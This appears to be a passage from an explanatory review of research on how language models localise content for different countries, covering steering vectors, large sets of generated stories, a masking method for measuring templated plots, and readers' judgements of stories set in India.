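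1. They give the model a question in Russian, with the options labelled A and B, and record the activation of the last token after one layer.
2. They give it the same question in English, with the options labelled 1 and 2, and replace the activation at the same point with the recorded one.
3. They check which answer comes out, then repeat this for every layer.

If the model answers "1", for George, the transplanted activation had no effect. If it answers "A" or "B", the activation carried over the answer to the Russian question. If it answers "2", for Sergey, the activation carried over the culture but not the answer, because the model chose the Russian name while using the English question's labels.

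This happened mainly between layers 23 and 30. When the researchers instead transplanted activations from a prompt with "I live in Russia" into the same prompt without it, the effect appeared in the same layers and was stronger. The researchers suggest that language and the country's name work through the same mechanism, but that language gives a weaker signal. The matching layers are consistent with this, but two different mechanisms could also operate in the same layers.

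### Steering instead of naming

The researchers then tried to produce the effect of the country's name directly, by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model writes. This list is called a steering vector. For a given layer:

- steering vector = average activation for prompts that name the country − average activation for the same prompts without the country
- new activation = old activation + α × steering vector

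Subtracting the averages cancels most of what the two sets of prompts share, such as the topics of the questions, and leaves the effect of the country's name. The number α sets the strength. With a negative α, the answers moved towards American ones.

The next table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer. The steering vectors were made from prompts in the local languages. The last column is the improvement from steering as a share of the improvement from naming the country.

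| Questions | Language alone | Steered | Country named | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 42.6% | 79.7% | 100% | 65% |
| Names | 60.7% | 73.7% | 90.9% | 43% |
| Written by o1-preview | 55.7% | 60.6% | 78.6% | 21% |
| CulturalBench | 75.2% | 76.9% | 86.0% | 16% |

Steering worked well for guessing the user's city but added little on the two sets that test knowledge of customs. The share of the gap it closed ranged from 25% for France to 63% for Russia. The researchers chose the layer and steering strength that gave the best results for each country, so these figures may be somewhat higher than they would be on new questions.

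A vector made only from the questions about names worked about as well as one made from all four sets of questions on two of the other three sets. On the third, cities, it raised the share of local answers to 66.7%, compared with 79.7% for the vector made from all four. So the vector made from names contains something more general than a list of Russian names.

The researchers also averaged the vectors of the other countries and applied the result to a country they had left out. In the test with five options, adding this "universal" vector raised the share of correct answers from 29% to 57% for Russia and from 22% to 37% for the United States. The vector may make the model give more weight to whatever the language implies about the user. A vector that only steered away from America couldn't have helped with the American questions. In the test with two options, however, the vector worked best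 for the United States when they subtracted it, as one would expect if it meant "not American". The researchers regard this evidence as preliminary.

### Whether steering avoids the caricature

Steering reduced the variety of Gemma's texts about a quarter as much as naming the country did. Averaged over the four non-English languages, the texts' similarity to one another was 0.342 with the language alone, 0.351 with steering and 0.380 with the country named.

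Veselovsky and colleagues think this is because the vector changes one late layer, and only while the model is writing, whereas a sentence in the prompt affects every stage of processing. A simpler possible explanation is that steering also localises less, so the texts may be more varied because fewer of them relate to the country. For example, when Gemma was steered towards the United States and asked to invent a holiday, it produced "National Gratitude Day", with family walks and thank-you cards. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare steered texts with texts from a weaker prompt that localises them to the same degree.

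GPT-4o also compared the steered texts with those written for a named country. The table gives the scores for each.

| Country | More stereotyped, country named | More stereotyped, steered | More faithful, country named | More faithful, steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bangladesh | 12.5% | 11.4% | 18.3% | 45.6% |
| Russia | 15.8% | 8.9% | 20.6% | 25.0% |
| France | 19.2% | 26.7% | 16.9% | 30.6% |
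| Turkey | 22.2% | 10.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| United States | 40.3% | 15.6% | 14.7% | 16.4% |

Steering did better in eight of the ten comparisons, but each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 10 points. The ranges are clearly separate only for American stereotypes and faithfulness to Bangladesh. In every country, steering also made the texts more stereotyped than the language alone did.

Some of the published examples are plainly wrong. When the researchers applied the vectors to an English request for a traditional dance, the Turkish vector produced the dabke, which Gemma's output attributed to Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. The Bangladeshi vector produced Bharatanatyam, a classical dance from southern India, and the French one produced the cancan, "a quintessential French dance". For a request for a local recipe, Gemma's output with the Russian vector was borscht, which it described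 as Ukrainian. OLMo-7B's output contained a similar mistake, a Korean in a kimono. A vector can evidently produce content from the right region but the wrong country, and even when the country is right, the content may be a cliché.

### Limits and later work

Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge that embeddings and a model's judgement are crude ways to assess the texts, and call for a study with people from the cultures concerned. They tested only five languages and no models trained to reason at length before answering. They also treat each language as belonging to one country, although Bengali is also spoken in India, and French on several continents.

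Steering methods based on language have the same problem. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), an entry in a language-technology competition, takes its vectors from texts sorted by language. Regions that share a language therefore often share a vector, and the team acknowledges that this confuses language with culture. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) uses two vectors, one to transfer knowledge a model learned in English and one to make its answers local. The two are nearly at right angles in deeper layers, so a researcher can strengthen one without much effect on the other. Steering toward local answers also worked best in deeper layers, which fits the patching results.

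*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up. Khanuja and colleagues reused the writing prompts with 22 countries, always in English, but built their vectors differently, using a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable subject, such as olive oil or tea. They ran 4,334 statements about the countries through the models, found the features that best revealed which country a statement was about, and averaged those features for each country. A country's steering vector is its average minus the average of all the other countries.

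When the prompt named no country, 33% of Gemma 2 9B's texts were closest to the profile of the United States and 27% to that of the United Kingdom. Two language models then judged steering against prompting with the sentence "I am from X". Steering won 48% of the comparisons on faithfulness to the culture and lost 24%. On rarity, the use of less common cultural details, it won 53% and lost 17%. Combining steering with the country's name did even better. Results varied by country. On faithfulness, steering won 19 comparisons and lost 3 for Thailand, but won 5 and lost 11 for Egypt, where the country's name seemed to be needed as well.

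These results suggest that models have learned more about many countries than a simple prompt brings out. They are weaker evidence that steering is better than naming the country, because Khanuja and colleagues set the steering strength for each country to the lowest value at which the steered texts outscored the prompted ones. That choice favored steering. The researchers also didn't measure stereotyping or the similarity of the texts, so the study doesn't show whether steering preserves variety.

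Their vector also resembles a caricature, since it keeps what distinguishes a country from the others, removes what they share, and amplifies the result. One of the features most specific to Russia concerns sanctions and geopolitics, which sounds more like foreign news about Russia than like life there. A judge that rewards rare details may not penalize this. Khanuja and colleagues warn that steering too strongly could produce caricatures, but they discarded the strongest settings only when the text stopped being fluent, which wouldn't rule out fluent caricatures.

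## Stories written for every nationality

Adding a user's country to a prompt makes a model's texts more stereotyped and often more alike, but the scores that show this don't measure whether the change is deep or superficial. A story for a Ghanaian reader might differ from one for a Norwegian reader in its whole plot, or only in the heroine's name and food. Two studies examined this by generating stories for nearly every country.

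In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Shaily Bhatt, Supriti Vijay and colleagues (2026) contrast templated localisation, where only the cultural markers change from country to country, with holistic localisation, where the culture also shapes the plot, setting, themes and values.

Two pairs of stories about honesty illustrate this. In the templated pair, Mark in Chicago and Biren in Bangalore each get too much change in a shop and go back to return it. Mark has been playing baseball and buys a sandwich, while Biren has been playing cricket and buys a samosa. In the holistic pair, Mark returns extra change to a bagel shop in Pittsburgh. Biren is a driver in Mumbai who is tired and almost home when he finds a passenger's bag and turns back to return it.

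Templated localisation is a problem when someone asks for a story from a country and gets a generic one with local names. But a publisher who is publishing the same story for children in several countries may want only the names and the food to change.

### One plot in 236 countries

The Norwegian and American stories come from a much larger set that Rettberg and Wigers collected. They had gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, 11,800 in all, changing only the nationality in the prompt. They later added 50 stories with no nationality. The whole set contains almost 20 million words, about as many as 200 novels.

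Most of the stories the researchers read have much the same plot as the American ones. The main character returns to a small town or village, or already lives there, and saves it with an event that brings people back to their heritage. In one story for Ghana, the elders are weary and the young people care only about their smartphones and the city, so the main character organises a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. Some of the Indian stories start with a main character who wants to leave her village for an education, but in many of these she comes back. The stories have almost no romance, and serious conflict mostly stays in the background.

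"Heart" is the most frequent word in the stories overall, and most countries' stories use it about equally often. The frequencies of "spirit", "village" and "tree" vary much more by country. All three are rare in the American stories, which take place in "small towns" and contain nothing supernatural.

The claim that one plot dominates everywhere is based on reading stories rather than counting plots. Rettberg closely read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories and sampled stories from many other countries, while colleagues from various countries read stories about places they knew. After about ten stories per country, the same material kept recurring. This is good evidence for the four countries she read closely but weaker evidence for the other 232, because a reader who already knows the pattern may find it too easily in a sample, and words like "heart" and "village" would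 fit many plots.

The prompt may also have contributed to the similarity, as Rettberg and Wigers acknowledge. They asked for a "potential" Norwegian story because, in early tests without that word, the model often summarised existing novels. When they later left it out, the model wrote most of the stories in the country's language instead of English. They used only one wording for the full set, and a different one might have changed the plots too.

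The journal *Open Research Europe* published the paper in July 2025 with the label "awaiting peer review". The University of Bergen's page for *AI Stories*, the project behind the study, lists the paper under 2026 but gives no review outcome. It is therefore safest to treat the paper as a preprint.

### Pines, trains and olive trees

The national symbols are as repetitive as the plot. Forty-one of the fifty Norwegian titles mention whispers, secrets or echoes, and none of the American titles do. The most common Norwegian title is "The Whispering Pines", but "whispering pines" is also the most frequent noun phrase in the stories for Andorra, where it occurs 68 times. So some of what looks like Norwegian local colour is a stock phrase that gpt-4o-mini also uses elsewhere.

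The main symbol in the American stories is the train. In some, townspeople leave for the big city by train, while newcomers arrive by bus. In others, the trains stopped running decades ago, and the empty station stands for the town's decline. In one of these, the main character restores the station and runs an old steam train that brings the neighbouring towns together. The Statue of Liberty and the American Dream, which a foreigner might expect, don't appear.

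The Palestinian and Israeli stories are a harder test of the single plot, because a story about either place can hardly leave out the conflict. Both sets use the olive tree as their central symbol, and it appears in nearly every Palestinian story. The Palestinian stories also use "stand" far more often than those of any other country, in phrases such as "stand firm" and "stand together", while the Norwegian stories mostly use the word in its literal sense.

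In one Palestinian story, a girl called Amal is picking olives with her grandmother when Israeli soldiers attack a group of young men nearby. The village protests, and the protests turn into tree planting and a festival. Then the soldiers return with rifles, and the story ends with the conflict unresolved. In another, soldiers force the villagers into a refugee camp, where they speak out against injustice and start painting murals. After years of protests around the world, a peace agreement lets them go home.

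In most of the Israeli stories, the main character has one Jewish and one Arab parent, or befriends an Arab neighbour. The main character's opponents are individuals or companies, such as masked vandals who try to destroy an artwork about peace, or a developer who wants to replace an olive grove with hotels. The friends win over the local people with a festival, a community artwork or stories about their heritage. When the word "war" appears, it often refers to the Second World War or the war of 1948.

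Rettberg and Wigers suggest two reasons why these stories are mild. Calls for violence may be so unusual in the training text that they disappear when a model reproduces what is typical. OpenAI may also have filtered out violent text and trained the model to avoid the subject. Rettberg and Wigers think both probably played a part, but a study of the finished stories can't separate the two.

Nationality can also change more than the names and scenery in these stories. Armies and refugee camps are part of the plot, and a story without a resolution breaks the usual pattern. In the story about Amal's village, the occupation provides a subject that a Norwegian or American story would not have, but the model still responds to it with a community event, a festival.

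### Seeing a country from outside

Rettberg and Wigers attribute the choice of symbols to where the training text comes from. On this view, the model has learned a visitor's associations with each country, as in their example of fjords and cruises, and repeats them in its stories.

The American stories support this explanation because they contain no spirits or other supernatural elements, while many of the European ones do. A realistic story about a dying railway town is written for readers who know the place and care about its problems, whereas a story about a forest guardian uses Norway as a setting for legends. Asking the model for a Norwegian story therefore seems to change the genre as well as the scenery, in the way one would expect from an outsider.

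The American stories overuse trains about as much as the Norwegian stories overuse pines, which counts somewhat against the explanation that the model overuses symbols because it has an outsider's view. If that were the only reason, stories about the model's home culture should have been free of overused symbols. The outsider's view may explain which symbols the model picks for Norway, but not why it repeats them so often.

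Writers from a country can also describe it for outsiders. Rettberg and Wigers compare the generated stories with what literary scholars call the "extroverted African novel", which an African author writes mainly for readers abroad. A Norwegian tourist board does something similar when it advertises fjord cruises in English. The generated stories may reflect the intended readers of the training text rather than its writers, and a prompt in English also suggests a foreign reader.

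Their dataset could help to test this. Most of the French, German and Indonesian stories were in those languages, despite the word "potential" in the prompt. If the model takes its symbols from text in the language it is writing, these stories should contain fewer tourist clichés than stories written in English about similar countries. Rettberg and Wigers left comparisons between languages to future research because their text-analysis software worked poorly on several languages at once.

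Some of their other suggestions are guesses. For example, they wonder whether online reviews of a birch-flavoured spirit called Freya helped connect the name with forests. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this because the company hasn't published the training data.

### From different words to different stories

Close reading can show that two stories have the same plot, but 11,800 stories are too many to read this way, so Bhatt and her colleagues looked for a way to measure templated localisation automatically.

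Their starting point was an earlier study, *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (Bhatt and Diaz, 2024), which had six models write children's stories on 35 topics for 193 nationalities. The wording varied more between nationalities than between stories for the same nationality. Many of the words most typical of a country in GPT-3.5 Turbo's stories were first names, such as "Raj" and "Priya" for India and "Oliver" for Britain. The Indian list also includes "temple" and "peacock", and the British one "Merlin". The Nigerian list has "Lagos", but also "simba" and "zuri", which come from Swahili, an East African language. OLMo-7B similarly used a Japanese kimono for Koreans.

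Bhatt and Diaz then checked whether countries with similar values got similar stories. For each country, they ranked the other countries twice, first by how much the wording of their stories overlapped with that country's stories, and then by how similar their values were in surveys. The correlation between the two rankings was small and positive when they used Hofstede's scores, and mostly small and negative when they used the World Values Survey. So the models changed their stories from country to country, but in ways that had little to do with differences in values. The test is rough, though, because shared names can make two countries' stories overlap, and stories can express the same values in different words.

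For the 2026 study, Bhatt and colleagues kept the nationalities and added 90 topics based on the two surveys and on a theory of moral values. The new topics include corruption and recognition, where one might expect national differences to affect the plot. A typical prompt was "Write a children's story about honesty for an Indian kid in English." Each of five models wrote five stories for every combination of topic and nationality, for a total of 120,625 stories per model.

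### How the masking works

The method removes the words that reveal a story's nationality and measures how similar the remaining texts are. In this invented pair, each story is one sentence long:

- Norway: Ingrid found a purse near the fjord and gave it back
- Ghana: Ama found a purse near the lagoon and gave it back

The researchers proceed in five steps.

1. They score every word by how strongly it is associated with each nationality. "Ingrid" and "fjord" get a high score for Norway, while "purse" gets a score near 0.
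2. For each nationality, they replace the highest-scoring words with the same placeholder. Both sentences become "*mask* found a purse near the *mask* and gave it back".
3. They train a classifier on the original stories to recognise which of the 193 nationalities a story is for, then test it on masked stories. They mask more and more words until it does no better than guessing. The words masked at that point are the cultural markers.
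4. They compare the masked stories on the same topic with one another. One of their measures is the number of four-word sequences that two stories share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two stories together.
5. They repeat the comparison after masking the same number of randomly chosen words.

Each invented sentence has eight four-word sequences. Before masking, the two sentences contain thirteen different sequences in total and share three of them ("found a purse near", "a purse near the" and "and gave it back"), so their similarity is 3 ÷ 13 = 0.23. After masking, all eight sequences are the same and the similarity is 1. If the Ghanaian story had been about Ama helping her aunt sell bread at the market, masking the markers would not have made it resemble the Norwegian one.

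The score in the first step is called normalised pointwise mutual information:

- score = log (P(word and country) ÷ (P(word) × P(country))) ÷ −log P(word and country)

P(word and country) is the chance that a word picked at random from all the stories is, for example, "fjord" and comes from a Norwegian story. The score is 0 for a word that is as common in Norwegian stories as in the whole collection. It is higher for words concentrated in Norwegian stories, and among words found only there, it is higher for the more frequent ones. If all countries' stories are equally long, a name found only in Norwegian stories scores 0.57 if it makes up one in 10,000 words of the whole collection, and 0.38 if it makes up one in a million.

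### What remained after masking

Before masking, the classifier recognised the nationality of GPT-4o mini's stories almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.968 compared with 0.005 for guessing. Masking the top 11% of words for each nationality reduced the score to the level of guessing. Across the five models, the share of words that had to be masked to reach that level ranged from 9% to 17%.

The table shows the similarity in four-word sequences between stories on the same topic for different countries. The last column divides this similarity by the similarity between stories for the same country, after masking the markers in both.

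| Model | Share of vocabulary masked | Original stories | Markers masked | Random words masked | Different countries ÷ same country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 0.0299 | 0.0376 | 0.0141 | 81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 0.0161 | 0.0206 | 0.0080 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 0.0093 | 0.0125 | 0.0040 | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 0.0218 | 0.0282 | 0.0120 | 74% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9% | 0.0075 | 0.0125 | 0.0044 | 71% |

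Masking the cultural markers made stories for different countries more alike in every model, by 26% to 67%, whereas masking random words made them less alike. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly insert these markers into a shared template.

The last column is the most informative. If nationality strongly influenced the plot, two stories about honesty for Indian children should be much more alike than one for an Indian child and one for a Norwegian child. After masking, they are only somewhat more alike. Even before masking, stories for different countries were 61% to 85% as similar as stories for the same country.

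### How far the figures support a shared template

Even with names and places masked, stories for the same country are more alike than stories for different countries, so some national differences remain. The classifier may have failed on the masked stories because Bhatt and colleagues trained it on complete ones, where names and places were probably the easiest clues. A classifier trained on masked stories might learn to use less obvious clues and recognise many of the nationalities.

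The 11% is also a share of the distinct words in the collection, not of the running text. Stories for 193 countries have a large combined vocabulary, so 11% of it could be thousands of words for each country. It is hard to tell whether the markers are superficial without knowing how much of a typical story they make up.

The absolute similarities are very low. For GPT-4o mini, the masked stories have a similarity of 0.0206. If two such stories each had 600 distinct four-word sequences, they would share about 24 of them, compared with 19 before masking. In the invented example, by contrast, everything except the markers was identical.

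Some of the shared sequences are ordinary phrases from children's stories. "There lived a young boy named", followed by a masked name, occurs in stories for all 193 nationalities, and "became a role model" occurs in stories for 192. A school with a masked name occurs in stories for 163. In a South Korean story, the school is named after the hanbok, a traditional Korean dress, which is a clear case of templated localisation, but giving a boy a local name barely counts as using a template. People writing children's stories about honesty in English would probably share many such phrases, and the study includes no human stories for comparison.

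Stories with little overlap in wording can still share a plot, however, as gpt-4o-mini's many stories of returning heroines apparently do. Counting shared sequences can therefore miss a common plot, and it can pick up stock phrases that have little to do with the plot. Bhatt and colleagues chose the method because it is simple and efficient, and they suggest that later work should compare events, characters and themes directly.

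The comparison with random masking is less useful than it seems. Random masking reduced the similarity between countries by 41% to 57%, but either barely changed or increased the similarity within a country. This suggests that the researchers drew one random set of words for each country and masked it in all of that country's stories. If so, a sequence shared by a Norwegian and a Ghanaian story would often have a word masked in only one of them, and the two would no longer match.

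A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If each country's stories lose a different random 11% of words, the chance that two stories both keep a given word or both mask it is 0.89² + 0.11², or 0.804. The chance that all four words of a shared sequence still match is 0.804⁴, or about 42%. Random masking would cut the similarity by more than half regardless of what the stories contained. For GPT-4o mini, the similarity fell by half.

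The rise in similarity after masking the markers is better evidence, since the markers also differ from country to country and masking them still made the stories more alike. But part of this rise is a side effect of the method, because replacing many different words with one placeholder creates new matches. In Gemma's stories, masking random words increased similarity within a country by 44%, nearly the same as the 45% from masking the markers.

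### Few matches with listed stereotypes

Templated localisation and stereotyping are separate faults, since a story can have a generic plot and ordinary local names. To measure stereotyping, Bhatt and colleagues compared the markers with SeeGULL, a dataset of stereotypes about people from different countries. Language models generated the entries, and the researchers used only those that at least one person from the region had recognised as a stereotype.

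Very few of the markers matched. In GPT-4o mini's stories, the highest shares were 1.9% for Australia, 1.3% for the United States and 1.1% for India, and no country's share exceeded 1.9% in any of the five models' stories. The paper's conclusion that many of the markers are stereotypical doesn't follow from these figures. The GPT-4o mini markers that did match were rated offensive on average for 19 of 61 countries, most of them in the Global South.

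But the low shares don't show that the stories contain few stereotypes. The published matches are mostly descriptions of people, such as "punctual" for Germans and "courteous" for the Japanese, while many markers are names. A Norwegian story full of fjords and forest spirits might not match anything on such a list. The method also counts a word regardless of how the story uses it, so "violent" would count even if the hero persuaded people not to be violent.

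Still, the United States is near the top, and Gemma's texts for users in the United States also got the highest stereotype score in the study by Veselovsky and colleagues. SeeGULL may simply cover American stereotypes well, but neither result suggests that a model's default culture is protected from stereotypes.

### Effects of the genre and the models

Using children's stories probably made the texts more alike, since these often end with a lesson and avoid serious conflict, whatever the country. The prompt was also for a story *for* an Indian child, which specifies the reader but not the setting. A story about an honest shopkeeper or a lost purse would fit that prompt for any country, so changing only the names could reasonably seem enough. That is harder to argue for the Bergen study, where the prompt was for a "Norwegian story".

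Both studies used short prompts, which leave nearly every decision to the model. Rettberg and Wigers did this deliberately to see the model's defaults, and they point out that writers who develop a story in conversation with a model can get much more interesting results. Neither study tested the most capable models available. All the Bergen stories came from GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, and none of the five models in the 2026 study was its developer's most capable when the researchers collected the stories. Stronger models may vary their plots more, or they may vary only the wording, which would lower the similarity scores without changing the template.

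### Whether the shared plot is Western

If the shared plot is Western, the stories are the Western default with foreign details added. Bhatt and colleagues call the template "culturally-agnostic", meaning it belongs to no particular culture, but they also warn that shared templates can impose Western values. Their measurements can't show whether the template is Western or culturally agnostic, because they measure how similar the stories for different countries are to one another. A template from Nigeria or Japan would produce the same figures if the models used it for every country.

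Rettberg and Wigers make a stronger case, based on the resemblance to the American Hallmark Channel's television films. They cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark films, in which 40% had a heroine who returned to her small hometown. Summaries of these films are easy to find online, and the training data of earlier OpenAI models may have included self-published novels with similar plots.

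gpt-4o-mini's stories only partly resemble Hallmark films, because they leave out the love story. Homecomings are also common in stories from outside the United States. To explain how scholars study plots, the paper uses Vladimir Propp's 1928 analysis of Russian folk tales, in which the hero leaves home and often returns. The model's stories start with the return, but it isn't obvious that this is particularly American.

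The values in the stories also fit poorly with the Western default in surveys, where OpenAI's models leaned towards self-expression. In the stories, including the American ones, the main character gives up her career in the city or stays in the village, and finds happiness by restoring tradition. If the models' stories followed the values in their survey answers, more of the heroines might leave home, as Askeladden does in Norwegian folk tales. Opinions and plots needn't agree, since many people with liberal views enjoy nostalgic films, but the difference makes it harder to treat the Western default as a single tendency that appears in both surveys and stories.

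The similar plots may also come from the training that makes models safe and agreeable. Rettberg and Wigers note that many novels and films center on subjects a model learns to avoid, such as violence and sexual exploitation. Without them, the model has fewer conflicts to write about, and a festival that brings everyone together is a safe ending. This would produce similar plots for all countries even if the original training text contained an equal number of stories from each.

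The fifty stories without a nationality could help show whether gpt-4o-mini's default is American, but the Bergen paper reports no separate results for them. If the default is American, they should resemble the American stories more than the others, with small towns and trains instead of villages and spirits. If they resemble all the national stories equally, the plot is part of the model's general template for stories rather than its template for American ones. The 2026 study can't be used for this comparison because it has no stories without a nationality.

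The Bergen project began with the hypothesis that the stories most common in the training data determine the plots a model writes. According to the project's description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of EU-funded research, the researchers plan to test this by training models on particular kinds of stories and analysing what the models write. The planned case studies include Scandinavian, Australian and either Indian or Nigerian stories. If a model trained mainly on Nigerian stories still wrote about a woman who saves her home town with a festival, something other than American films would have to explain the plot.

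## Portrayals judged by people from the culture

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) asked 132 people, nearly all of them from India, whether they recognised themselves in generated stories set in places they knew well, which counting shared phrases can't show.

### Seven kinds of misrepresentation

In the first stage, nine people in three focus groups and fifteen in individual surveys read stories GPT-4 had written in English about festivals, weddings, childhood or daily life in the places they came from. They highlighted whatever seemed wrong and explained why. Two of the researchers and an outside colleague sorted the comments into seven kinds of misrepresentation.

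| Kind | In the story | The reader's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural inaccuracy | A wedding guest wears a mundavalya, a piece of jewellery from Maharashtra | Only the bride and groom wear it |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune are decorated for one wedding | Nobody is that rich |
| Cliché | The smell of filter coffee, "a staple in every South Indian household", wakes Rajeev | Many South Indians prefer tea |
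| Oversimplification | The decorations at a wedding in Kolkata are called rangoli | The local art is called alpana |
| Factual error | A boy rides a camel into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur | There is no desert there |
| Linguistic error | A woman is introduced as "Phuphaji (aunt)" | A phuphaji is an uncle |
| Logical error | The conductor of a school bus hands a girl a ticket | School buses don't have tickets |

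A cliché can contain accurate details. Filter coffee is South Indian, and the reader objected only to the claim that every household drinks it. In a story set in Amritsar, a family eats rajma chawal (beans and rice) and sarson ka saag (mustard greens) at the same meal. Both dishes are typical of the region, but people don't usually eat them together. These examples fit Cheng and colleagues' definition of caricature because the details identify the place but are exaggerated.

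Oversimplification is nearly the opposite fault. People all over India know this kind of decoration as rangoli, so using that name for alpana makes a wedding in Kolkata sound like a wedding anywhere in the country. A test that treats India as one culture would count rangoli as correct. OLMo-7B made similar substitutions when it dressed people in a "robe" instead of a kimono.

The categories of cliché and unlikely scenario overlap. In one story from Rajasthan, students go to school in angrakhi and lehenga, traditional clothes that a reader said were more suitable for festivals. Bhagat and colleagues count this as a cliché, but they count a drum playing at a school's morning assembly as an unlikely scenario. Both details bring something ceremonial into an ordinary school day. One participant said of the stories, "I would say the writer is not from India".

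### How often readers objected

For the main study, Bhagat and colleagues hired 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages. Each read five stories of about 1,000 words set in their own area, some in English and some in one of 13 Indian languages. Six models wrote the 540 stories. The annotators marked phrases they found problematic, categorized and explained each problem, and rated how relatable each story was.

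They marked something in 88% of the stories. They made 2,925 marks in total, or 5.42 per story, which is about one for every five sentences.

These figures often reflect problems other than caricature, since a misspelt name counts as much as a cliché. Stories in Indian languages with a moderate amount of online text had 56% more marks than English ones, and those in languages with little online text had four times as many. Most of the extra marks were for language errors.

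Bhagat and colleagues chart the mix of categories but don't state what share of the marks were clichés or oversimplifications. In the English stories, cultural inaccuracies were the most common category, at 0.8 per story, so clichés and oversimplifications averaged at most 0.8 each, or 1.6 together. They probably made up a smaller share of the marks in the other languages, where language errors dominated.

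The annotators also had reasons to find fault. They knew AI systems had written the stories, and they had instructions to mark anything that seemed wrong, awkward, out of place or clichéd. The instructions gave filter coffee as the example of a cliché. The annotators read no stories by Indian writers for comparison, so it is unclear how many marks a good human story would get. A writer from Mumbai might also make several mistakes in a story about a village in Assam.

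The prompts also encouraged clichés. One was for a story about a tourist learning a family's unfamiliar traditions, and another was for a school celebration with descriptions of clothing, food and music. A third was for a character who returns home after many years to celebrate a local festival, which is similar to the plot gpt-4o-mini repeatedly wrote without being asked.

Comparisons between places are more informative, because all the annotators followed the same instructions. The median number of marks was one higher for places with fewer than 100,000 people than for cities of a million or more. Cultural inaccuracies and factual errors increased most, while logical errors showed no consistent trend, so the stories about small places weren't worse in every way. The models have probably seen less text about these places. Similarly, Li and colleagues compared countries and found that OLMo-7B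 had memorised fewer symbols of cultures that appeared in fewer documents.

The number of marks on a story correlated only weakly with its relatability rating (−0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation in ratings. A vague story may contain nothing to correct and still feel as if it could happen anywhere.

### Whether the models knew better

Bhagat and colleagues turned the marks into questions to find out whether the models lacked the necessary knowledge. A language model drafted each question from the marked phrase and the annotator's comment. In one example, a worshipper in a story offers roses to the goddess Kali, and the question is which flower people traditionally offer her (hibiscus).

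Sixty-one people then checked the questions, corrected some and rejected others. The resulting question bank, TALES-QA, has 568 questions in English and 1,115 in Indian languages. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o compared the answers with the correct ones.

| Model | English, all questions | English, from its own stories | Indian languages, all questions | Indian languages, from its own stories |
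| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aya 32B | 69.4% | 72.2% | 41.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.2% | 71.2% | 57.6% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.0% | 74.1% | 58.1% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4% | 75.7% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% | 86.7% | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 78.0% | 74.1% | 72.2% |
| **Average** | **76.9%** | **76.3%** | **59.8%** | **59.6%** |

The most revealing columns are those for a model's own stories, which contain questions about mistakes that the same model had made. In English, the models still answered about three-quarters of these questions correctly, so they often wrote something wrong even though they could give the right answer when asked. The steering experiments also supported this conclusion.

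Questions are easier than stories, though, because they identify the detail that matters. A model asked which flower belongs to Kali only has to recall it, but to get the flower right in a temple scene, it must also recognise that the choice matters, and roses are common in scenes with flowers. Some of the questions are also multiple choice, so a model can guess.

Lack of knowledge is a better explanation in Indian languages, where the models got about 40% of the questions wrong. Aya got 63.5% of the questions from its own stories wrong. But some of these failures may come from misunderstanding the question. The question bank also covers only part of the problem, since it has 1,683 questions for 2,925 marks.

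The results are least helpful for clichés. The model that wrote about filter coffee clearly had the information that people in South India drink it, which made the cliché possible. To avoid the cliché, it would have needed information about how many households drink something else, or about readers being tired of seeing the coffee. Some of the questions do test whether a model can identify which of several sentences contains a cliché. But Bhagat and colleagues report accuracy by model and language, not by type of misrepresentation, so it isn't clear whether models can identify the clichés they write.

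### Generic text or mistakes

Bhagat and colleagues describe two ways a model can fail. It can write generic text with few cultural details, or include many details and get them wrong. If a model could reduce one fault only by increasing the other, stories with fewer clichés and mistakes would always be blander.

GPT-4.1 listed the cultural items in each story, such as foods, clothes, rituals, places and terms for relatives. Matching these items with the annotators' marks gave the share that were misrepresented.

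| Model | Items per story | Items per sentence | Marks per story | Share of items misrepresented | Relatability (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.0 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 69.6 | 1.8 | 7.8 | 11.4% | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.5 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 4.5% | 4.1 |

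Llama is the paper's example of the generic failure, because it had the fewest marks per story but also the fewest cultural items. Gemini is a clear exception to the trade-off. It used the most items, got the smallest share of them wrong, and had only slightly more marks per story than Llama. Across the six models, the correlation between items and marks per story is about 0.1. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but these results don't suggest that stories with more cultural items must contain more mistakes.

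It is also doubtful that Llama's writing was generic. It used 2.1 cultural items per sentence, the same as Gemini. Based on the figures, its stories had about 22 sentences and Gemini's about 41, so Llama seems to have used fewer items in total mostly because its stories were shorter.

The share of items misrepresented also seems to include most of the language errors along with cultural mistakes, since it nearly equals the total number of marks divided by the number of items (for Gemini, 3.9 ÷ 87.1, or 4.5%). A model that writes poor Tamil will therefore score badly on this measure even if it portrays Tamil culture accurately.

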